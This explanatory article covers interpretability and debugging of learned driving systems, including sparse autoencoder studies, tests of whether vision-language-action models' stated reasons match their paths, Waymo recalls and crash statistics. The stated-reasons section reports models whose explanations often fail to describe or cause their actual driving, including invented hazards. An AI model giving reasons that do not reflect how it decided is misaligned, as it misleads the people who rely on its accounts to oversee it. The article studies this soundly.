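Engineers could try to read the numbers inside a network one at a time, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks learn more features than a layer has numbers, so they spread each feature over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a fixed set, which usually contains more features than the layer has numbers.

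The autoencoder approximates the layer's activity *x* as *Dz*. Each column of *D* is the pattern of one feature, and *z* lists how active each feature is. In a common version, the autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z* and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the difference between *x* and *Dz*.

Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) equals 3 times the first pattern plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder uses 5 times the third. People look at the scenes in which that feature is most active, and if nearly all of them show a car ahead, they call the feature "car ahead". To test the feature's effect, they set the 5 to zero, rebuild the layer's activity and run the rest of the network.

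If the planned path changes, the feature affects the driving, whether or not its name is right. The features also depend partly on the autoencoder's settings. If the autoencoder had been allowed two active features in the example, it could have described the same activity differently.

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an autoencoder into GTRS just before the step that scores paths. The autoencoder had 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once. One feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was very active in a scene where GTRS selected a straight path, but it counted against that path. A feature can therefore be very active without supporting the system's decision.

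The researchers built a circuit, a simplified map of which features influence which scores. They first estimated each influence by multiplying the feature's distance from its average by the score's sensitivity to that feature. For example, if a feature is 3 above its average and the score rises by 0.1 for each unit the feature increases, the estimate is 0.3. They then took the features with the largest estimates, set each one to its average and measured how much the scores changed. They kept only the stronger links in the circuit.

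Several features responded to a car ahead, and together they influenced every score. One of them, feature 58, influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the recordings, in which a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a traffic light. The network may have learned a shortcut, since a car ahead doesn't determine whether it is legal to go.

The link between the feature and the score is causal within GTRS, but it isn't necessarily a fault. A stopped car is useful evidence about a traffic light that the camera cannot see clearly. The link becomes a fault if GTRS gives the car more weight than a plainly visible light. Engineers could test this by changing the colour of the light in the image while keeping the car in place. The circuit is based on only the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, so the link may be weaker in ordinary traffic.

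### What happened when three features were off

Motzkus and Bernhard next switched off three features in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and features 59 and 71 because both were closely correlated with 177 and also influential. The three did not include feature 58, and Motzkus and Bernhard did not report what any of them represents.

| Score, out of 1 | With the autoencoder | With three features off |
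|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Keeping to the permitted direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Not causing a collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Inserting an autoencoder lowered GTRS's overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, even though the autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the layer's activity. The 0.096 gain in the table is measured from this lower score, so the gain over the unmodified planner is only 0.069.

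The scores come from NAVSIM's evaluation set, and Motzkus and Bernhard mention no separate data for choosing the features. If they chose and tested the features on the same scenes, part of the gain could be luck. Suppose switching off a feature never has a real effect, but the measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. Switching off the best of 256 features would still appear to raise the score by about 0.028. The risk is smaller here because they chose the features by their influence instead of taking the three with the best results, but ruling it out would still require a test on new scenes.

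The comparison of autoencoders gives a better reason to doubt the repair. With no features switched off, autoencoders of the same type but different sizes produced overall scores from 0.418 to 0.552, and one with 1,024 features did better than the unmodified planner. Small disturbances to this layer can evidently change the score by about as much as switching off the three features did. Switching off other sets of equally influential features would show whether the choice of these three mattered.

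The result also looks more like a general shift towards caution than a repair. Progress fell by 16%, and Motzkus and Bernhard describe the changed planner as more conservative. A car that covers less distance has fewer chances to leave the road or hit something. Engineers might get the same result without an autoencoder by giving progress less weight when GTRS combines its scores. The case for a repair would be much stronger if switching off the features led to fewer collisions than that simpler change at the same level of progress.

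The experiment can't show whether the car-ahead shortcut did any harm, because the traffic-light score was almost perfect throughout. Switching off a feature has a practical advantage over retraining because engineers can do it immediately and undo it. But the change applies in every scene, so they still have to check for regressions.

### Features in a planner trained on rare scenes

In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues published a study of SMTS, a planner they trained on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public collection of rare scenes. SMTS receives one front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It generates 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. Over five seconds, the chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's. SMTS averaged 7.77 on Waymo's rater score, compared with 7.69 and 7.65 for two other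 planners trained on the same samples.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features, 24 of them active at once, on a layer that also has 384 numbers. Features that tended to be active together formed four main groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The researchers could recover the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy by checking which group was most active in a scene.

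That accuracy doesn't show that the planner can interpret the road scene, because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. Most routes also go straight, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes were straight. Always guessing "straight" would be right that often.

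To check whether the features also depended on the camera, the researchers combined 9,000 images with each of the three instructions and two histories of the car's motion. The instruction and the motion alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image, by itself or in combination with them, accounted for the other 33%, so the planner was using its camera.

Editing the images gives a more direct test of what a feature responds to. The researchers used software to produce 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, keeping the instruction and the motion the same. Among other changes, the software turned green lights red in 193 images, added pedestrians to 145 and added stop signs to 46. In one scene, turning the lights red strongly changed a few features and made the planner stop instead of driving on. In another, adding a clearly visible stop sign shortened the path only slightly.

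Some image edits changed more than they should have. In one, the software put a stop sign in an odd place, distorted the scene and removed parked cars. If a feature responds to that image, it may be responding to the missing cars rather than the stop sign.

The researchers then increased one feature at a time and let the planner finish its calculation. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active when a red light appears, and increasing it by hand should make the car brake. They compared these two effects for the features that responded most to the edits. The directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to an edit explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

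Individual features could still control the car quite reliably. Increasing feature 137 led to more braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. But this feature belongs to the group for fast straight driving, and the researchers picked it as the best of 340. Engineers can therefore find a feature that slows the car without knowing why the car normally slows.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner's choice among its 50 paths. A small added network that took the features as input reduced the average error by 3.4%. The reduction was 2.7% when the input was the layer's original numbers, so most of the improvement did not depend on the autoencoder. All of the study's tests were open loop, so they don't show whether any of these changes would improve the driving.

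### Stated reasons

A vision-language-action model produces text about the scene as well as a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write one sentence giving a decision and its cause, such as moving right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. An engineer could read this sentence in the log without special tools, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual information without making the path depend on the text.

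Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model made its decision. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even when its stated reasons were no better or had become worse. The link between reasoning quality and path quality was weak and inconclusive.

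Researchers can test the connection between a driving model's text and its path more directly by changing the text and leaving the images alone. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's stated decision with a different one, or deleted the text, and measured how far the path moved. Because any change of wording can move the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras.

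| Model | Shift from a changed decision | Shift from deleted text | Shift from blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |

The content of the text clearly affected the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned, but only about a fifth as much as the cameras did. Deleting the text changed the path little more than paraphrasing it did, so the model could plan nearly the same path without stating a reason. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings, so they are less comparable with the others.

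Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *VLADriveBench*, using closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with sentences about a car that required braking. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than with the model's own text. Text about accelerating slightly lengthened the planned path. As a control, they put the model's own text back through the same procedure, and the planned path did not change.

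ORION's text also affected its driving, but not because of its meaning. One passage that normally came with braking shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres, and shuffling its words barely changed that effect. Replacing the passage with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's stated intentions had generally matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did, so agreement between the text and the driving is poor evidence that the text caused the driving.

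Nguyen and colleagues also came close to debugging a model by reading its text. On a suburban road in the simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and it failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When they replaced its text with text about accelerating, it finished every time. This is good evidence that the false reasons helped to stop the car, although it doesn't explain why the model produced them. Alpamayo had not been trained on images from this simulator, so the camera images probably influenced its driving less than usual, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the effects they measured as upper limits.

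Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a conflicting result in *CausalDriveBench*. When they gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, its path did not change. But they tried this in only one scene, so it is much weaker evidence than the hundreds of recordings that Manalu and colleagues used. The broader results in *CausalDriveBench* give a better reason not to judge a model by its text. Across 13 models, how well a model answered questions about causes in a scene was essentially unrelated to how accurately it planned a path. Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-smallest path error but answered only 37% of the questions correctly, fewer than random guessing would.

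### Whether the reasons describe the path

A model's text can influence its path and still describe it badly. Manalu and colleagues looked at unedited cases in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of recordings. Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

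This test may be too strict for Alpamayo, whose text often describes small planned moves within a lane. If the road bends to the right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane can still end up to the right of where it started. Measuring the movement relative to the lane would be fairer. Even so, the typical end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only a centimetre, so an engineer could not have used its text to tell which way the car would go.

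The researchers also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object as still present, which shows that the text responds to the scene. The path did not always change to match the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its stated decision from moving right to moving left, but its path stayed almost the same.

Training can make a model's stated reasons more consistent. Foutter and colleagues trained a model by rewarding reasons that fit the scene, each other and the path. In artificially edited rare scenes, it responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading existing model. But they point out that a model could give perfectly consistent reasons for a decision it made in another way.

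A driving model's stated reasons can be useful as a warning even if they don't determine its path. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports 15,968 tests in which researchers disturbed Alpamayo R1's sensor data. When the stated reason changed, the path moved by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. A severe disturbance could have changed both, so the result doesn't show that the change in text caused the change in path. A car could still treat a sudden change in its stated reasons as a sign of trouble. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies ways to check the text against the path while the car is driving.

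### Use on deployed cars

Among these methods, readable outputs have the clearest documented use at a company with cars on the road. Tesla's engineers use them for debugging, according to Elluswamy. The studies of sparse features and stated reasons used research planners or models that anyone can download, and none of them reports a repair to a deployed car. Motzkus works at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, and Nguyen and colleagues work at Uber, but they ran their published tests on benchmarks and in simulation.

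## Waymo and Tesla faults on the road, 2025–2026

Companies rarely publish how they fix the software in cars that carry passengers, so most public evidence comes from regulators. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report as a recall. A software recall usually means an update, and the cars may stay in service. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its driverless taxis were passing stopped school buses. It was the company's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo filed two more in May and June 2026, over how its taxis handled flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

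### How the cars began passing school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Passing it is illegal in every state. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* cites NHTSA's count of 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses between 2014 and 2023.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software version dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on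 to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

By Waymo's account, the older features had not caused this behaviour before the August version, so this was a regression. The fault resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues describe, but Waymo did not say whether the prediction method or the older features were learned or hand-written. An edit to a hand-written prediction rule could have caused the same fault.

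The first case Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring.

On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus, as described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car came out of a side street on the bus's right, where students were getting off. It stopped, drove around the front of the bus, and then passed the extended stop arm on the other side. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign from its angle. If so, the Atlanta car may have failed for a different reason from the one in the recall report.

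After a television station broadcast video of the Atlanta incident, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It had one report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other incidents.

### The November repair

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars passed. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before its next regular update, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software was meant to stop cars from prioritizing getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

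The repair took 56 days, from the first known case to the last update. Waymo's engineers had traced this fault to a specific interaction between two parts of the software, which they could describe in a few sentences.

The Austin school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and used them to record Waymo cars passing stopped buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district documented 19 cases, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

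Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had occurred since 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November and some of the five may have been running the old software. Waymo counted only the 12 citations it had traced to this fault, the last on 14 November, whereas the district counted every pass, so some of the district's cases may have had another cause.

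The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Its recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

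### Violations after the repair

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. The company later described the session as a joint effort to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests it wanted more examples of how bus signals can look.

The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin lists one each on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, by which time every car had been running the repaired software for weeks. These brought the district's total for the school year to 24.

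Investigators have published a detailed account of only one of these later cases, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

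The software correctly stopped and, despite Koopman's worry about remote assistance, detected that it needed help. But the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it even though the signals were still on. Waymo could train its assistants better, show them clearer images, or add a check that keeps the car still while it detects an extended stop arm. None of these fixes would involve explaining a network's weights. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also investigating the other Austin cases, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

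Waymo responded to the criticism by saying that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and that its performance around school buses had materially improved since the update. The crash figure does not measure how often its cars pass school buses illegally, since a car can do that hundreds of times without hitting anyone, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car, and no school bus was involved. NHTSA (2026) is investigating that case separately.

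Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo with other drivers. Waymo's 24 violations were a very small share of the more than 7,000 the district had issued, but about 98% of drivers who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison treats Waymo's whole fleet as one driver. This is unfair as a measure of how often its cars break the law, because together they may meet far more buses than any one person does. It is fairer as a test of whether Waymo learned from its mistakes, because one update changes every car.

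Comparing rates requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the number is not in the published record.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified in the earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential and that a recall query is not a finding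 that the repair failed.

Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the cars may not have gotten worse. The period since the repair is much longer than the two months between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following ten, for example, most would have come after the repair even though the rate fell from 10 a month to 3. The rate per mile would have fallen further, because Waymo's fleet also grew. The incidents since the repair do show that the problem continued on a scale that NHTSA considers worth a second inquiry.

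Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If accurate, the company's claim would be good evidence of progress. The Austin district reported five violations in the five weeks from 11 December to 14 January. At that pace, it would have recorded about 20 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. With 20 citations expected, receiving none by chance would be very unlikely. However, an illegal pass leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police decide to act. Waymo might also have changed when and where its cars drive near buses, which would reduce citations without improving the software.

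Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* adds that Waymo would welcome further talks about how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating. The bus case is one reason for such talks, because Waymo filed the recall 23 days after finishing the repair it describes.

### What the filings reveal about causes

In its school-bus recall report, Waymo left NHTSA's "Description of the cause" field blank but gave a cause in its description of the defect. It attributed the defect to the combination of the new prediction method and the older features for priority vehicles. Waymo did not publish the code, data or tests behind this explanation, so nobody outside the company can check it.

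The public record does not show which part of the software failed, if any did, in the incidents after the repair. Several causes are possible, and each would need a different fix. The repair may have been incomplete, or it may have worked as intended but left other situations in which a car could pass a bus. Some buses may have light patterns that the cars recognise poorly, which would explain the data collection in December. Remote assistants may also have given wrong answers in more than one case.

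In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions that led to each potential violation. If video, planned paths and predicted movements did not make the car's behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo was to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. The published record does not include Waymo's answers.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a repair meant to prevent this, but this doesn't prove that the repair failed because the software was opaque. Waymo seems to have understood the original fault well, and the one later incident with a published explanation involved a human error. The case would support the argument about opacity if NHTSA found in its query that Waymo's engineers could not explain the later passes, or that retraining had removed one fault and introduced another.

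### Flooded roads and freeway construction

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed, and drove into it.

The car's perception system had therefore detected the danger, but the car responded wrongly. A rule to stop for any water that might be too deep would have prevented this, but it would also make the car stop for some harmless puddles on fast roads, where the traffic behind could hit it. Elluswamy's puddle at Tesla raises the same problem of judgement, with less at stake.

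Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These measures did not change how its software drives through water. When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing a permanent remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

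NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents that preceded the construction-zone recall. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Waymo also mentions "other events" without giving a number, so the total of 13 cases is a minimum.

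Waymo attributed the fault to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo's update addressed both, and also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company installed the update on every car between 16 and 29 June, but still wrote "and/or" in its amended report of 2 July. As with the car that brakes late behind a truck, a repair aimed at several possible causes doesn't show which of them caused the fault.

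| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall number | 25E084 | 26E026 | 26E035 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Start of the affected production period | August 2025 | March 2022 | March 2022 |
| Interim limit on driving | None | Weather controls and map changes | Restrictions on freeway driving |
| Software repair | 5–17 November 2025 | Still in development in May 2026 | 16–29 June 2026 |
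| "Description of the cause" field | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Waymo traced the bus fault to one software release, so engineers could compare the versions before and after it. The other two recalls cover production dates back to March 2022, and Waymo named no release that introduced either fault. So the cars may never have handled these situations reliably, in which case engineers had no earlier working version to compare or go back to.

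### Operating limits as a stopgap

The interim remedies for floods and construction zones were hand-written limits on where and when the cars could drive, which narrowed their operational design domain. Even if a network chooses the car's path, people can write a rule to keep the car off a freeway without knowing why the network fails there.

Such limits are quick to introduce and easy to check and reverse. They also rule out trips that would have been safe, and they cover only the danger they were designed for. A limit based on heavy rain won't help if a burst water main floods a road on a dry day. Waymo's measures after the Phoenix incidents did not prevent the Bay Area incidents a month later. The Phoenix zones were planned closures, which a company can put on a map in advance. In the Bay Area, the cars passed between cones that separated an open lane from a closed one, so they had to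 recognise the closure as they reached it.

In its final remedy for construction zones, Waymo both updated the driving software and changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and give remote assistants more ability to help a car that enters one. Someone therefore still has to keep the list of planned closures up to date.

Waymo accepted limits on its service for floods and freeways but not for school buses, although a time limit for school buses would have been just as easy to write. The Austin district had proposed the exact hours, a little over eight per school day, and Waymo could have applied them without understanding the fault. The company may have judged the risk to be lower because no car had hit anyone. The district's proposal would also have closed the service during the busiest hours of the day, whereas the flood limits applied only in some weather and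 the freeway limits left other streets open.

### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has also opened two investigations of Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving software. In October 2024 it began to examine how the software performs in conditions that reduce visibility, such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. It had reports of four crashes in such conditions, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened the second investigation, into traffic violations such as driving through red lights. According to BGR, 58 incident reports prompted it.

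These numbers are not comparable with Waymo's. Tesla says its customers are using driver assistance and remain responsible for watching the road. If a driver brakes in time when the software starts to run a red light, nobody may report it, so 58 is not a count of the software's mistakes. Both the software and the driver must also fail for a Tesla to cause a crash, so an investigator has to find out why the software went wrong and why the driver didn't step in.

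### Rare conditions and common ones

The school-bus fault occurred in a common situation, not one from the long tail of rare ones. If each of Austin's 519 buses makes 20 stops a school day, they make more than 10,000 stops in total, and the law defines what a driver must do at each one. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and its cars did not show this fault until the August release, so a lack of school-bus recordings did not cause it. More fleet data would not have prevented the fault, but better testing of the new version on situations that earlier versions had handled correctly might have.

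A common situation can have rare variants. A bus seen from a side street with its signals hidden is much less common than one seen from the front, and so is a bus with an unusual pattern of lights. If the later incidents involved such variants, they would support the argument that a network can learn the typical case well and still fail to generalize to rare ones.

Floods are closer to the long tail, because cars seldom meet water too deep to drive through. But Waymo had clearly foreseen them, since its software could detect such water and the limits it imposed on 20 April added to existing ones. Its problem was choosing the right response. A large fleet may not help much with this, because few human drivers show what to do at a flooded lane on a fast road, and those who drive through safely set a misleading example.

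Although freeway construction is common, the 13 listed events happened on only three days. When every car runs the same software, one misleading arrangement of signs or cones can cause the same error in each car that reaches it until someone intervenes. Counting the events as 13 independent failures would therefore overstate how many kinds of construction zone the software handled badly. Shared software also makes repair easier, because Waymo could restrict the whole fleet at once and then update it in two weeks.

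The Tesla investigations involve red lights and low sun, which are also everyday conditions. Engineers could have listed the situations in all of these cases in advance. This is only weak evidence against the long-tail argument, because regulators mostly hear about faults that recur or that somebody films. A failure that happens once in a billion miles, in a situation that fits no recognised type, is unlikely to lead to a recall.

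## Whether a good safety record can replace an explanation

Regulators investigate faults one at a time, but passengers and pedestrians may care more about how often the cars hurt anyone. On this view, the difficulty of debugging learned driving matters less than it seems. Nobody can inspect a human driver's brain either, yet people let each other drive. A company can measure how often its cars injure people, and if they do so far less often than human drivers, the public can trust the system even if nobody can explain its decisions.

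The comparison with humans is only partly right, because a learned system needs a longer record of its own than a person does. An examiner can pass a new driver after a short test, without knowing how that person would handle a flooded road, because the new driver resembles millions of people who already drive, with the same kind of eyes and the same fear of a crash. Networks resemble one another less. Codevilla and colleagues found that even two networks trained on the same data can develop different faults.

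People also disagree about whether injury rates settle the matter. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, contrasts two opinions. A neurosurgeon argued in the New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works overwhelmingly well, and that driverless cars should spread quickly for the same reason. A writer with a forthcoming book on driving intelligence objected that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted, and that a drug company cannot excuse deaths by saying people would have died anyway.

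The neurosurgeon has the stronger argument about deaths, because a drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't, and people may die in both groups. But pedestrians don't agree to take part as trial patients do, and driving software changes, while a drug stays the same throughout its trial.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rate over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with that of human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a reason for this weighting in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. After one driverless service in San Francisco launched commercially, the human crash rate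 for its mix of streets was over 30% higher than the county average.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. It shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals in this table are approximations calculated from Waymo's rounded figures, with the human rate treated as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
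| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large. The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag-deployment crashes, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

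The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars when their operating conditions change, summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo. Compared with all human-driven vehicles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with the newest vehicles only, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo has no equivalent comparison of crash rates with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

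The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and decided which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. They counted 64 for Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. However, they relied on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports.

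### Crashes outside the count

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, a Waymo car ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes.

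In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not qualified to drive. The car stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

Waymo's rules exclude this crash from the comparison with humans because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo car. The contact rule is fair in one way, since police data also leave out vehicles that weren't hit. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, their crash rate will leave out some of the harm they cause.

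### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of death rates because its cars haven't driven far enough for one. The rule of three shows how far a company has to drive without a death to show that its death rate is below a given level. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/*n*. The true rate could be higher, but a higher rate would have produced a death within *n* miles at least 95% of the time.

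*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million death-free miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover them.

Waymo has driven almost that far, but with one death. According to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot in September 2025, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. One death raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a company would need to drive about 435 million miles without a second death to show that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

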